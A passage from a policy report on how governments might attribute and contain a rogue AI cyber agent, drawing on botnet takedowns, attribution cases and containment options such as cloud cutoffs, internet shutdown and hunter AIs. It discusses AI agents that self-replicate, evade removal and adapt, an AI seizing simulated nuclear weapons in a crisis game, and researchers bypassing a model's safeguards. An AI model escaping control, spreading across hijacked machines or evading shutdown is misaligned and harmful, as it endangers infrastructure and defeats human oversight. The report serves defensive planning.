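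| German air traffic control | August 2024 | Germany blamed Russia, December 2025 | About 16 months |

The Colonial Pipeline attackers were identified quickly because criminals who want a ransom have to contact their victims, but a rogue AI might never announce itself. Even when a gang is identified, its name may not reveal where its members are. *2025 Cyber Activity Balance* (Rottinger, Bendiek and Hemmelskamp, 2026) found public attributions to a criminal group for 23 of 41 ransomware attacks in EU countries in 2025, but most of those attributions did not give a country of origin.

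The dates probably overstate how long governments take to form a private view. Rottinger and colleagues note that media reports pointed to Russia soon after the breach of German air traffic control, more than a year before Berlin made an official accusation. Ukraine's security service blamed Russia for NotPetya within four days, although it was already fighting Russian-backed forces and might have suspected Moscow whatever the evidence. If people were dying, a government would act on its private judgement long before publishing it. A joint response would still take longer if allies wanted to check that judgement for themselves.

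### Why attribution is slow

Attackers usually work through other people's computers. In February 1998, intruders broke into US military networks while Washington was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq. Some of the traffic came through the United Arab Emirates, and officials suspected Iraq. Within weeks, the FBI traced the attacks to two teenagers in California and a young Israeli hacker who had coached them. A hasty response could have targeted the wrong country. An AI agent that moves through hijacked machines in several countries, as the one in the Palisade experiment did, could leave a similar trail even if nobody planned it.

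Companies also hold much of the evidence. In September 2025 Anthropic noticed that someone was using its Claude model to break into companies and government agencies. It spent ten days mapping the operation, and in November it publicly blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic could investigate quickly because the hackers were using accounts on its service. Hackers running their own copy of an open-weight model would have left no account records, and investigators would have learned little about who they were from knowing which model they used.

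Shamir and colleagues report that officials in the European exercises depended on what FlowGPT's developer chose to share about its risks. In a real attack, companies in several countries might hold the records officials need, and each may want a legal order before releasing them.

Some of the best evidence about who is behind an attack is secret. When the United States blamed North Korea for the Sony hack, several outside experts found the published evidence unconvincing. The New York Times later reported that American officials had been confident partly because the National Security Agency had broken into North Korean networks years earlier. They could hardly have said so at the time without alerting North Korea to the breach.

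The same secrecy makes it harder for allies to agree. SWP's *Attribution* (2021), a study from a Berlin research institute, examined Europe's response to five attacks, including WannaCry and NotPetya. It found that attribution was slow and relied on intelligence from NATO partners. Each EU country decides for itself whom to blame, and some have far better intelligence than others. The EU imposed sanctions over WannaCry and NotPetya only in July 2020, about three years after both attacks.

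Attackers can also imitate one another. In February 2018, malware disrupted the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in South Korea. The malware's creators had included clues that pointed to a North Korean group, but American prosecutors charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack in October 2020. AI could make this deception easier. *Synthetic APTs* (2026) warns that AI agents could reproduce the documented methods of known hacking groups, so investigators could no longer rely on an attacker's style to identify who was responsible. They would then depend more on payment trails, server records and intelligence from human sources, which usually take longer to collect.

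Even when technical findings are solid, a response may be delayed until someone decides what to do with them. *Tabletop exercise on cyber crisis with Malaysia’s security sector* (2026), from the Kuala Lumpur think tank ISIS Malaysia, found that attacks could spread within hours while agencies took days or weeks to coordinate. Players were unsure whether the attorney-general should check the findings before the government named an attacker. Governments could settle such questions before a crisis at almost no cost.

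### "It was our AI, but we lost control of it"

A state might admit that it built the attacking AI but say that it had lost control of it, and this could be true. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) argues that agents built for cyberwarfare could go rogue. Sulmeyer notes in *Artificial intelligence and the risk of strategic cyberattack* that attackers have struggled to predict the effects of their own operations even with less autonomous tools.

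A deliberate attacker would also have good reason to say it had lost control. The government in the earlier example thinks there is a 64% chance that its rival attacked deliberately. If a rival that had lost control would admit it 90% of the time, and a guilty one would make the same claim 50% of the time, the government should lower that probability to about 50% on hearing the claim. Under the invented losses above, its best choice would then change from no-regret measures to cooperation. But if guilty states realise this and make the claim as often as honest ones, the claim carries no information and the probability stays at 64%.

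Damage in the rival's own country would not prove that it was telling the truth. NotPetya also hit Rosneft, Russia's state-controlled oil company. The attack was deliberate, but it seems to have spread further than its makers wanted. Similarly, a state could order an AI agent to attack one target and then lose control of it. The state would be guilty of the original attack, but other governments might still need its help to stop the agent. Whether the state would be legally responsible for everything the agent did is a separate question.

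A state that really has lost control of its AI may also keep quiet. The Davis Center's *Race Against the AI* describes a 2018 crisis game at Harvard in which a software crash let an AI take over the American team's simulated nuclear weapons and prepare a first strike. The players asked, "How do we signal that this is an error?" They stopped the launch with about five seconds left and did not tell the Chinese, Russian and NATO teams until the final debriefing. This was only one game, but the silence is understandable, because speaking up would have revealed a weakness and how close the team had come to attacking. If a government hid an incident like this and its AI later carried out a real attack, it would find it harder to persuade others that the attack was unintended.

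A government that tells the truth could still be in serious danger if others don't believe it. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about a rival's AI, whether or not they are right. A government that thought the confession was a trick might mobilise, and the rival that confessed might then withhold the help needed to stop the agent.

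The claim would be more credible if the state took steps that a deliberate attacker would avoid. It could issue a warning before anyone accused it, shut down its own data centres that were running copies of the agent, and hand over the agent's logs and the passwords to its control servers. It could also give foreign experts a copy so they could test whether the agent ignored its owners' instructions to stop. An honest state would also be reluctant to take these steps, especially if the agent was a secret weapon, so a refusal to share a copy would not prove guilt.

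Records made before the attack might help. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) describe meetings in Shanghai and Beijing that April where they presented a method for spotting early warning signs of loss of control. If the United States and China monitored for similar signs, a government could point to warnings it had recorded before the attack. It could forge those records afterwards, but this would be harder if it had already shared some with the other side. The planned US-China incident channel could deliver such evidence, but officials would still need a way to check it.

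The evidence might point to both an accident and a hostile act. *Responding to the Unknown*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes an exercise that began with a possible loss of control at an AI laboratory and then added signs of foreign interference. If a foreign state had sabotaged the laboratory's safeguards, the laboratory's government could truthfully report a loss of control, but the saboteur would bear much of the blame.

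### What governments can do without an answer

The RAND players identified several no-regret measures that they could take without knowing whether China was responsible. They wanted to strengthen cyberdefences around critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centres that might be compromised, and plan how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles.

The WannaCry worm spread to about 150 countries in May 2017 and disrupted British hospitals. On the first day, a British security researcher noticed that it tried to contact an unregistered web address. He registered the address, which largely stopped the spread because the worm shut itself down on machines where it got a reply. Organisations could also install a security update that Microsoft had already published. Neither measure required knowing who was responsible, and the United States did not publicly name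 North Korea until seven months later. An adaptable AI agent is unlikely to have such a convenient off switch, but closing the flaws it uses would help no matter who had released it.

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) suggests a way to find more measures like these. It varies AI cyberattack scenarios by whether anyone intended the harm, how widely available the capability is, and whether a human approves the important actions, which gives eight combinations. Planners could check a proposed measure against all eight and look more closely at any case where it would do harm.

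Even measures that pass this test can be risky. Isolating a data centre might cut off a hospital that depends on it, and a rival could see stronger military communications as preparation for war. A government could reduce the second risk by telling the rival what it was doing, though the rival might not believe it. The RAND players also doubted that the United States could carry out a wide shutdown of vulnerable machines. They did not know which machines were most at risk, and the government would need help from the companies that made and ran them.

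Preparation would make some of these measures much less disruptive. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* recommends investing in resilient infrastructure with analogue backups, such as manual controls that work without a computer network. Installing them across a power grid could take years, so governments would get little benefit from starting after an attack. With backups already in place, they could disconnect suspicious systems with less fear of leaving people without electricity or water.

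Saving evidence is probably the most worthwhile step of all, because it usually takes little effort and could help governments identify the attacker sooner. Before wiping an infected server, responders can copy its memory and logs, along with any part of the agent still on it. They may be tempted to skip this when a hospital needs its computers back, so an emergency plan should specify who will make the copies and where they will go.

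## How have countries stopped criminal networks spread across many jurisdictions?

Police and companies have repeatedly cut criminals off from hijacked computers in many countries at once. These operations usually take hours or days to carry out, but they follow months or years of preparation, and the criminals sometimes rebuild. Defenders organised within weeks against the Conficker worm in 2009 and kept its author from using most of the infected machines, but millions of computers stayed infected.

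### How a takedown works

The controller of a botnet may use its hijacked computers to send spam, steal passwords or let other criminals into company networks. The computers' owners rarely notice. The infected machines check regularly for instructions, so if defenders can take over whatever the machines contact, the criminals lose control even though the malware is still installed.

Researchers first map the network by infecting their own machines, taking the malware apart, and listing the servers and web addresses it relies on. Prosecutors then need legal authority in each country with an important server, since a German warrant doesn't bind a Canadian hosting company. Police contact points can have data preserved in the meantime, but seizing a server normally requires a local court order.

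On the agreed day, police in all the countries shut down the criminals' servers together, because the criminals could use any left running to direct the infected machines to new servers. The defenders usually redirect the machines to their own server, called a sinkhole, which records the address of each machine that connects. Clean-up takes longest, because internet providers and national response teams then have to find the machines' owners and persuade them to remove the malware.

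### Conficker: a hundred registries in three weeks

On 23 October 2008, Microsoft released a patch for a serious flaw in Windows. Four weeks later, the Conficker worm began spreading through unpatched computers. *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a history the Rendon Group wrote for the US Department of Homeland Security, reports that sensors at the research institute SRI were detecting about 3,000 infected computers an hour on 20 November, barely more than usual, and 115,000 an hour by nine the next morning.

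Machines infected with Conficker used a formula to generate 250 new web addresses each day and checked them for instructions, so there was no fixed server to seize. Because Conficker's author needed to register only one of these addresses, defenders had to block all 250 every day.

The security firm FireEye had recently kept criminals out of another botnet, Srizbi, for about two weeks by registering addresses. The criminals regained control when FireEye could no longer afford to register more. Conficker's opponents avoided that problem because ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the internet's naming system, waived its fees.

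The defenders were mostly volunteers from security companies, universities and the registries that manage web addresses. They set up a mailing list on 28 January 2009 and met a week later in Atlanta, at a conference that was already planned. By 12 February they had registered every Conficker address for the next ten days. They had worried about getting China's help, but the Chinese authorities agreed quickly once a public holiday ended.

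The author responded on 16 February by releasing a version that could receive updates without contacting any of the listed addresses. Another version, discovered later that month, was set to generate 50,000 addresses a day from 1 April, spread over 116 endings such as .hn for Honduras. About 110 of those endings belonged to countries or territories, each with its own registry. The volunteers had less than three weeks to enlist those registries.

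ICANN had never tried to contact all the national registries in an emergency, so it improvised. Some registries had to check their domestic law first, and some wanted a court order before blocking an address that somebody already owned. One accused ICANN of threatening it. But the vast majority cooperated, and on 1 April the group blocked all the addresses.

The response would probably still have worked if a few registries had refused to block their addresses. If the 50,000 addresses were spread evenly, each registry was responsible for about 430 a day. Each infected machine tried only 500 of the 50,000, so the malware's author would have reached about 1% of the machines that day by registering one open address. But those machines could then have passed an update directly to others, so even a few open addresses were worth blocking.

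A missed address mattered more with the older versions, because every machine tried the whole list. On 10 and 17 March, the group mistakenly failed to register two addresses, and the author used them to move more machines to the new version. Nearly a million machines eventually switched. On 7 April, in the last known update, the author used the machines' direct connections to install software that tricked people into paying for fake virus protection.

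The Rendon Group reports that nearly everyone interviewed considered the blocking a success. Removing the worm from infected computers went badly. A year after it appeared, between five and thirteen million computers still had one of its older versions. Some national registries later stopped helping because of the cost. Law enforcement agencies followed the working group's mailing lists but did not formally contribute, and the worm's author was still unidentified when the history came out.

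### GameOver Zeus: a takedown without the suspect

The GameOver Zeus botnet stole bank logins and had taken more than $100 million by 2014. Alston Privacy explains that any infected computer could pass instructions to the others, so police could not disable the botnet by seizing one central server. In January 2013, researchers took over nearly all the machines, but the operator won them back through a few they had missed.

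The successful operation against the GameOver Zeus botnet began on Friday 30 May 2014. It followed months of technical analysis, investigation and legal paperwork, according to CrowdStrike's *GameOver* (2014). A US court order allowed the defenders to redirect the infected machines, and police abroad seized servers. ASIS's *DOJ Announces Disruption of "Sophisticated Botnet* (2014) says the FBI worked with more than ten other countries, but CRN's *Zeus Gameover Botnet Disrupted In Crackdown Tied To CryptoLocker* counts ten in all.

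Over the weekend, the operation freed about 300,000 of the 500,000 to 1 million infected computers, according to Engadget's *Multinational operation busts Windows botnet that infected half a million PCs* (2014). By mid-July, US officials said that nearly all the active machines were out of the criminals' control and that the number of infected computers had fallen by 31%.

American prosecutors charged a Russian, Evgeniy Bogachev, with running the network. He was still at large when *Hacker ring dismantled after stealing $100 million* (Kopytoff, 2014) reported the charges, and he has never faced trial in the United States, since Russia has tolerated many such groups. A new version of the malware appeared within six weeks, but it stayed far smaller, and the original network did not recover. Defenders evidently do not need an arrest to stop a network, at least when they can take over all of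 it before its operator reacts.

### Emotet: two years of planning, ten months of relief

The Emotet malware infected computers through malicious Word documents, and its operators sold access to those computers to other criminals. Police in eight countries took control of several hundred servers in the last week of January 2021, according to Eurojust's *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021). Packet Storm's *Emotet* says the operation took two years to plan.

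Infected machines accepted software from Emotet's servers, so the police could remove the malware as well as block it. Arete's *Good Europol Hunting* (2021) describes how they used the seized servers to send out an update that would deactivate Emotet. The update removed it from the machines in April 2021. This was legally delicate, because police in one country were changing software on strangers' computers in others, but it cleaned up far more machines than letters to their owners probably would have.

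ITPro's *Europol takes down 'dangerous' Emotet botnet* reported at the time of the takedown that some experts doubted Emotet was gone for good. In mid-November 2021, a separate botnet called TrickBot began installing a new version of Emotet on machines it already controlled. Police had removed the old copies, but people who knew how to run the business were still free and had partners who could help them start again.

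### Operation Endgame and Sality

Since May 2024, police in Europe and North America have repeatedly targeted the tools that ransomware gangs rely on, in a campaign called Operation Endgame. In June 2026, six countries, Microsoft and other companies took action against 326 servers and 142 web domains over about two weeks, according to *Global Cyber Strike Disrupts SocGholish, Amadey, and StealC Malware Networks* (Albanian Daily News, 2026). *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials* (Otto, 2026) reports that nine countries seized another 235 servers and 257 domains in November.

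Both rounds hit StealC, a program that steals passwords. Dutch police have watched continuously for new StealC servers since June. Politie's *Internationale actie maakt netwerken van cybercriminelen onschadelijk* (2026) reports 102 removals by 12 November, or about five a week, and the Dutch carried out 80 of them. This sustained effort demands more from police than a single strike. The criminals kept rebuilding, but the repeated losses probably made their business less profitable.

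Sality, a botnet dating from 2003, had no central server. Each infected machine kept a list of others that relayed messages. Martin (2026) explains in *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted* that on 31 August 2026 the security company CrowdStrike fed false entries into these lists until the machines lost contact with one another and with their operator. Authorities in the United States, Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania seized web domains that the machines could have used to get new malware.

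The Europol-backed operation cut off more than 15,000 computers from the botnet. The Brussels Times' *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices* (2026) reports that the botnet had up to a million devices at its peak, so most of its decline came before the operation. Nobody has publicly identified the operator, who might rebuild it.

### Does preparation have to take so long?

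| Case | Countries | Preparation | Main action | Lasting effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conficker, 2009 | Registries in over 100 | About two weeks at first, then under three weeks to enlist national registries | Daily blocking for more than a year | Author largely shut out; millions of machines still infected a year later |
| GameOver Zeus, 2014 | About 10 | Months | A few days | Original network did not recover; suspect still free |
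| Emotet, 2021 | 8 | Two years | Within a week | Returned after less than ten months |
| Operation Endgame, June 2026 | 6 | Not published | About two weeks | StealC kept rebuilding |
| Sality, August 2026 | 4 | Years | About a day for the main strike | Too early to say; operator free |
| Operation Endgame, November 2026 | 9 | Not published, but StealC under watch since June | Within a week | Too early to say |

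Most of these cases involved long preparation and a short strike. Conficker is the exception, mainly because the volunteers asked for something much easier. They wanted registries to reserve addresses that mostly had no owner, which usually required no evidence against a suspect and no court order. They also left the infected machines alone.

Police may need less time to prepare in an emergency than they have taken in past operations. Emotet had existed since 2014, and investigators had good reasons to wait until they understood the whole network and could strike everywhere at once. If it had been shutting down hospitals every day, they would probably have acted sooner with a less complete plan. But the 2013 attempt to take down GameOver Zeus shows the risk of haste, because it missed a few machines and that let the operator regain control of the rest.

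The published record also overstates how often takedowns succeed. Police forces announce their successes but not their failures, such as an operation that one country's prosecutor would not approve.

Companies and volunteers did much of the work in nearly every case. CDRinfo's *FBI Cleanups GameOver Zeus, Cryptolocker Botnets* lists 13 companies and other groups that helped against GameOver Zeus. Six of them, including Microsoft and the nonprofit Shadowserver Foundation, had also worked on Conficker five years earlier. Shadowserver also helped with Sality and the November round of Endgame. Working with the same people saves time because they already know each other, but such a small group would struggle to handle two emergencies at once.

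### The PHP repair of October 2026

An even faster joint response came in October 2026, although it fixed software flaws before criminals could make much use of them. PHP, a free programming language used by about 70% of websites, had two flaws that could let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*, reports that researchers at the security firm Calif, with some help from AI, had developed working attacks earlier in the year and told PHP's maintainers.

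The maintainers planned to release the repair on 22 October, but the flaws' reference numbers began circulating online at around 15:00 UTC on 20 October. About five hours later, Calif accidentally published a video of its attack. Constantin (2026) explains in *A structural failure* that the maintainers brought the release forward by only a day because distributors were still preparing the versions that most users install.

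The fix came out at 13:40 UTC on 21 October, less than 23 hours after the leak, according to EconoTimes' *PHP's Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026). About four minutes later, WordPress published *Critical PHP Security Release* (2026), which urged site owners to act immediately. Arghire (2026) found in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that attackers had been trying to exploit the flaws since 17 October and that their activity surged after the release. Even so, Whittaker judges that defenders largely averted a wave of mass hacking.

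Each site owner was changing their own machines, so nobody needed a foreign court's permission. Many owners only had to install an update from a source they already trusted, and did not need to understand the flaw.

The speed of that one day is a little misleading, though, because a PHP developer had spotted one of the flaws in 2024. The security team considered several repairs, but each had a drawback, such as breaking compatibility with older software. The team worked by consensus, which slows multilateral bodies too, and feared choosing badly, so the work stalled for months. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) gives an inside account of the delay, which, according to Constantin, the foundation called "a structural failure".

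The team was also a small group of volunteers and contractors with limited time, according to *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026). A volunteer prepared some of the installable packages for the emergency release. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the maintainers had to repair seven more critical flaws in November, one of them because an October fix was incomplete.

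A patch also helps only those who install it. One security firm estimated that in January 2009, more than two months after Microsoft published the patch for the flaw Conficker exploited, 30% of Windows computers still lacked it. Even when installed, a patch doesn't remove an intruder who has already used the flaw to get in.

### How far the comparison carries to AI

Botnet takedowns are a good guide to stopping an AI threat only if the threat depends on a central point. If criminals steer their agents from a few servers, police can seize those servers, much as they seized Emotet's. If the agents use a model on a company's servers, the company can cut them off even faster.

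The copies in the Palisade experiment had no such central point, since each ran its own model. Defenders can sometimes beat a network without a centre, as CrowdStrike did with Sality, but its method worked because Sality's machines relied on one another for commands and new malware, and isolating them cut off both. Cutting communications between copies of an AI agent would help by stopping them from coordinating, but a copy that carried its own model and goal could go on attacking alone.

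The other serious difference is how fast an agent might adapt. Conficker's author was quick for a human, releasing five versions in about four and a half months. The version that got around the address blocking came out four days after the defenders announced their group. A capable agent might change its methods within hours, separately on each machine. A map of the network that took investigators months to draw would then be out of date before a judge saw it.

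This advantage is limited because a copy that discovers a better way to hide can help the others only by communicating with them. Defenders could trace those messages and perhaps forge them, as CrowdStrike did with Sality's lists. Copies that never communicated would be harder to find through one another, but each would have to learn everything for itself. No one has yet tried a takedown against adaptive agents, so it is hard to say whether communicating would help the copies more than it would expose them.

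An AI's need for computing power gives defenders an advantage they lacked against Conficker, which could hide on an ordinary office computer because it used very little of the machine's capacity. Few office computers could run the largest model in the Palisade tests. Investigators could start with the companies that rent out powerful GPUs, which are far fewer than the owners of several million home computers, though the AI's activity there can look much like ordinary AI work.

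Hijacked consumer devices would be harder to search but would also be weaker hosts. If an agent had to split its model across several devices, like the TV boxes in the Anthropic test, unplugging one could halt that copy until it found a replacement.

An AI agent would probably be harder than a botnet to remove from each machine but easier to remove overall. Emotet's victims didn't have to do anything because the malware accepted an update from servers that police controlled. An AI agent wouldn't accept such an update unless its makers had designed it to, so technicians might have to wipe machines one at a time. That approach failed against Conficker, which had infected millions of machines. It looks much more feasible for a few thousand GPU servers whose owners are known and pay for the electricity, provided that the countries hosting them are willing to help.

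## Which containment measures need many countries, and what does one refusal cost?

A single government can stop an AI model that runs on the servers of a company under its authority, as the US government did within hours in June 2026. Removing every copy of an agent that carries its own model would require help from every country that hosts one. The damage from a refusal depends mainly on how many copies the refusing country can run. If the United States refused, the effort would probably fail. A refusal by a country with few powerful computers would do far less damage, but copies there could keep reinfecting other countries for as long as it held out.

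### Gruetzemacher's classes of measure

Gruetzemacher sorts containment measures into three classes by severity. Class 0 measures disrupt one facility at most. Class 1 measures shut down whole computing clusters or cloud regions, or cut parts of the network. Class 2 measures shut down power grids and factories, which would probably disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people. Gruetzemacher would reserve Class 2 measures for a threat to humanity's control over its future.

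The right way to trigger a measure depends on the kind of incident. For accidents, the measures should be circuit-breakers, which trip automatically and reset quickly, like the rules that halt stock trading in a crash. If an AI resists, officials would have to authorise each step deliberately and keep it in place until they had confirmed the threat was gone. Gruetzemacher thinks governments could install circuit-breakers now with little political difficulty, whereas measures against a resisting AI need approval at the level of national security.

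More severe measures usually need more countries, but there are exceptions, since a nuclear-armed state could do Class 2 damage by itself.

| Measure | Who has to act | Rough class | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw a model that runs on its developer's servers | The developer, or one government with authority over it | 0 | Copies of the weights elsewhere keep running |
| Close accounts and servers at cloud providers | A few large companies at first, then many small ones | 0 or 1 | An agent can look like an ordinary customer |
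| Cut a country off from the internet | That country's government | 1 | Copies already inside keep running |
| Release an AI that hunts the agent | One state could start it, on other people's machines everywhere | 1 | Its makers could lose control of it too |
| Shut down the global internet | Companies and governments in many countries | 1 or 2 | A complete shutdown is probably impossible |
| Damage electronics with nuclear explosions in space | One nuclear-armed state | 2 | It could start a nuclear war |

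Gruetzemacher expects a sudden jump from Class 0 to Class 1, because an agent that has spread beyond one data centre is unlikely to be in only two or three. Governments might therefore get little warning before an incident that one company can handle becomes one that needs a dozen countries.

### One government: the June 2026 withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both used the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted organisations for cyberdefence.

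Three days later, at 5.21 p.m. on a Friday, a letter barred all foreign nationals from using either model. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The US Commerce Department gave the company roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls the practical effect "a global kill switch".

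The order worked so quickly because Anthropic obeyed it and controlled the servers the model ran on. Reddie (2026) explains in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that the weights of such models stay in the United States while people use them from abroad. Reddie adds that once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can practically contain their spread.

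The US government acted because researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used the model to identify software flaws. In one case, Fable also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many weaker models could find the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, considered the bypass much more serious and said Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. But if Anthropic's tests were right, other models could still find these flaws after the order, which could not make Moonshot withdraw Kimi K2.7.

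The legal basis was also uncertain. Rozenshtein thinks the Commerce Department probably relied on its power to require one company to get an export licence, immediately and without public consultation. The department had used that power to block sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model. It is also unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. Another company might have gone to court instead of complying.

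Two side effects would matter more in a real emergency. Rozenshtein points out that shutting out foreign employees could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. The government exempted these employees on 26 June. Withdrawing a model to contain one threat could also leave a country's allies less protected against another. Selected American organisations were allowed to use Mythos again on 26 June, but foreign organisations that had been using it to defend their networks had to wait longer. Dean Ball, who briefly served in the Trump administration, complained that the order shut out even Britain (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

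It took hours to stop the models but 18 days to restore them, partly because companies and governments had no agreed way to judge how serious a bypass was. Officials may hesitate to stop a model quickly if they don't know how they would decide to switch it back on.

### A few countries: cloud providers and national networks

An agent that carries its own model still needs hardware, though the model's developer can't stop it. Much of that hardware belongs to a few companies. According to data compiled by Oxford University researchers in 2025, American and Chinese companies ran more than 90% of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work. An American provider can close an account on its servers in Frankfurt or Singapore for breaking its terms of service, usually without a court order. Two governments and perhaps a dozen companies could therefore cut off an agent's access to machines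 in many countries.

Other governments might not welcome this. Germany could reasonably object if an American company, at Washington's request, switched off a server that a German hospital was using. The providers would also need to know which customers to cut off, and the agent could move to a smaller company with looser checks. If providers shared payment details and login patterns, it would help them recognise an agent that one of them had already removed, though privacy law could slow the sharing.

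Gruetzemacher warns that Class 1 measures assume the AI depends on infrastructure the authorities can reach. A capable adversary might already have moved to home computers and other consumer devices, in which case closing cloud accounts would achieve little.

A government can also isolate its national network. During mass protests in January 2011, Egypt's government had internet providers cut almost all their connections within about an hour, and most of the country stayed offline for five days. Isolation would stop new copies of an agent from arriving and existing copies from receiving instructions from abroad. But existing copies could keep spreading inside the country, and the country's technicians would find it harder to get foreign help. Isolation also does more harm to everyone as more countries choose it. If thirty governments cut off their networks in the same week, the result would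 be close to an unplanned worldwide shutdown.

### Shutting down the global internet

RAND's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines more drastic options: a global internet shutdown, electromagnetic pulses from nuclear weapons, and specialised AI tools. The United States might attempt these quickly and alone against a rogue AI that had spread worldwide and threatened humanity, but Vermeer concludes that none is likely to be reliable.

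One of three ways to attempt an internet shutdown is to disrupt routing, the process by which networks tell one another which addresses they can reach. If the largest backbone companies all withdrew that information at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. But most of those companies are probably outside the United States, and monitoring systems might reverse the change automatically. A clever AI might also set up routes through smaller networks.

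The domain name system, which turns names such as example.com into numerical addresses, is an easier target. Twelve organisations run the 13 root servers at the top of the system. Nine have their headquarters in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. However, they operate nearly 2,000 copies of these servers around the world. Other computers also store recent answers, so some lookups would still work at first after a shutdown, but Vermeer estimates that most would fail after about a day. By then the AI could be using numerical addresses, so the shutdown might hinder people much more than it hindered the AI.

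The remaining option is to disconnect the internet's physical links. The internet has more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks meet, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private links would keep working. Several of the largest exchanges are in Brazil, Germany, the Netherlands and Britain, so the United States would need those countries' help or would have to attack infrastructure on their territory.

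All these methods would do serious harm in countries that had not agreed to them, because payments, emergency services and industrial controls now depend on the internet. They would not delete any copies of the AI, and engineers would have to search for those copies without being able to email one another.

Vermeer's pessimism comes partly from assuming an extremely capable AI. A weaker agent that depended on a model running elsewhere would stop as soon as it lost its connection to that model. But its developer or hosting company could probably stop it without shutting down the internet, so the case for a global shutdown is poor against weak agents as well as strong ones.

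### Nuclear pulses and hunting programs

A nuclear explosion high above the Earth produces an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics on the ground. Each explosion would create a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, an area slightly larger than Portugal. Vermeer calculates that covering the United States, without Alaska and Hawaii, would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150.

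Even then, the computers might survive. A windowless building with metal siding would weaken the pulse about tenfold, and large data centres may have similar protection. Power grids are more exposed, so the attack could severely disrupt the response to the AI while leaving some of its hardware intact.

Countries that had not consented could lose their electricity. They might also mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear war and respond with their own weapons. The effects are hard to confine. In 1962, an American test called Starfish Prime put out streetlights in Hawaii, some 1,400 kilometres away, and damaged Ariel 1, Britain's first satellite.

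Vermeer considers AI tools more promising, though still highly speculative. One such tool, "digital vermin", would copy itself onto as many machines as possible and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs. Another, a "hunter/killer" AI, would find and delete the rogue AI's copies. It could use entire data centres, while the rogue AI would have to steal its hardware. But Vermeer doubts that people could keep a hunter under control and still give it enough freedom to defeat the rogue AI.

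Either tool would have to break into computers all over the world, and a country that had not been consulted could easily take it for a cyberattack. In August 2003, somebody tried a crude version by releasing Welchia, a worm that entered Windows computers through the same flaw as the harmful worm Blaster, deleted Blaster and tried to install Microsoft's patch. Welchia generated so much traffic that it disrupted networks, including Air Canada's check-in system.

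The study deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to one data centre. Vermeer argues that planning with partners before a crisis would make fast local and national responses possible, and that such responses look more promising than one country acting on the whole world. But some countries might not take part.

### The weakest-link problem

Economists have studied joint tasks like this since the 1980s. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) compares three rules for how individual efforts combine. Under the usual rule, the result is the sum of everyone's efforts. Under the weakest-link rule, the result depends on whoever does least. Hirshleifer's example is a low-lying island where each resident maintains the sea wall along their own land, so the height of the lowest section determines whether the island floods. Under the best-shot rule, only the greatest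 effort counts, as when several gun crews fire at one incoming missile and a single hit is enough.

Hirshleifer found that shirking is less of a problem under the weakest-link rule than under the usual rule, even though one shirker can ruin everything. Residents have a strong reason to maintain their own section of wall, because their neighbours cannot save them if they neglect it. Shirking is worse under the best-shot rule, because everyone can hope that somebody else will do the work.

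The economist Scott Barrett applied these ideas to governments in *Why cooperate?*, which describes weakest-link tasks as those that "depend on the states that contribute the least". Eradicating a disease is a standard example, because the virus can return from any country that still has it. In 2003 and 2004, leaders in northern Nigeria who doubted the safety of polio vaccines boycotted vaccination, and polio spread to 20 countries, according to *Coincident polio and Ebola crises expose similar fault lines*.

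Smallpox eradication barely succeeded, even though in theory every country should have been willing to do its part. *The Smallpox Eradication Game* (Barrett, 2007) explains that some countries were too poor to eliminate the disease alone, and others were slow to pay for them. The money was hard to raise even though the benefits of eradication were more than 400 times its costs. Anomaly (2009), reviewing *Why Cooperate?*, notes that weakest-link tasks give rich countries a selfish reason to help failed states. They would have the same reason to help a country that wanted to remove a rogue agent but had nobody who knew how.

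The number of countries needed depends on the task. Finding a flaw in the agent that everyone can use against it is a best-shot task, where one success is enough, so governments may each wait for someone else to fund the search. Reducing the number of copies depends mostly on the combined effort of the countries that host them. Deleting the last copy is a weakest-link task, so a single host country can prevent it by refusing.

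Hirshleifer's reassuring result assumes that every participant wants the task to succeed. A government may not want this if it benefits from the agent or fears its rivals more than it fears the agent.

### A simple model of one refusal

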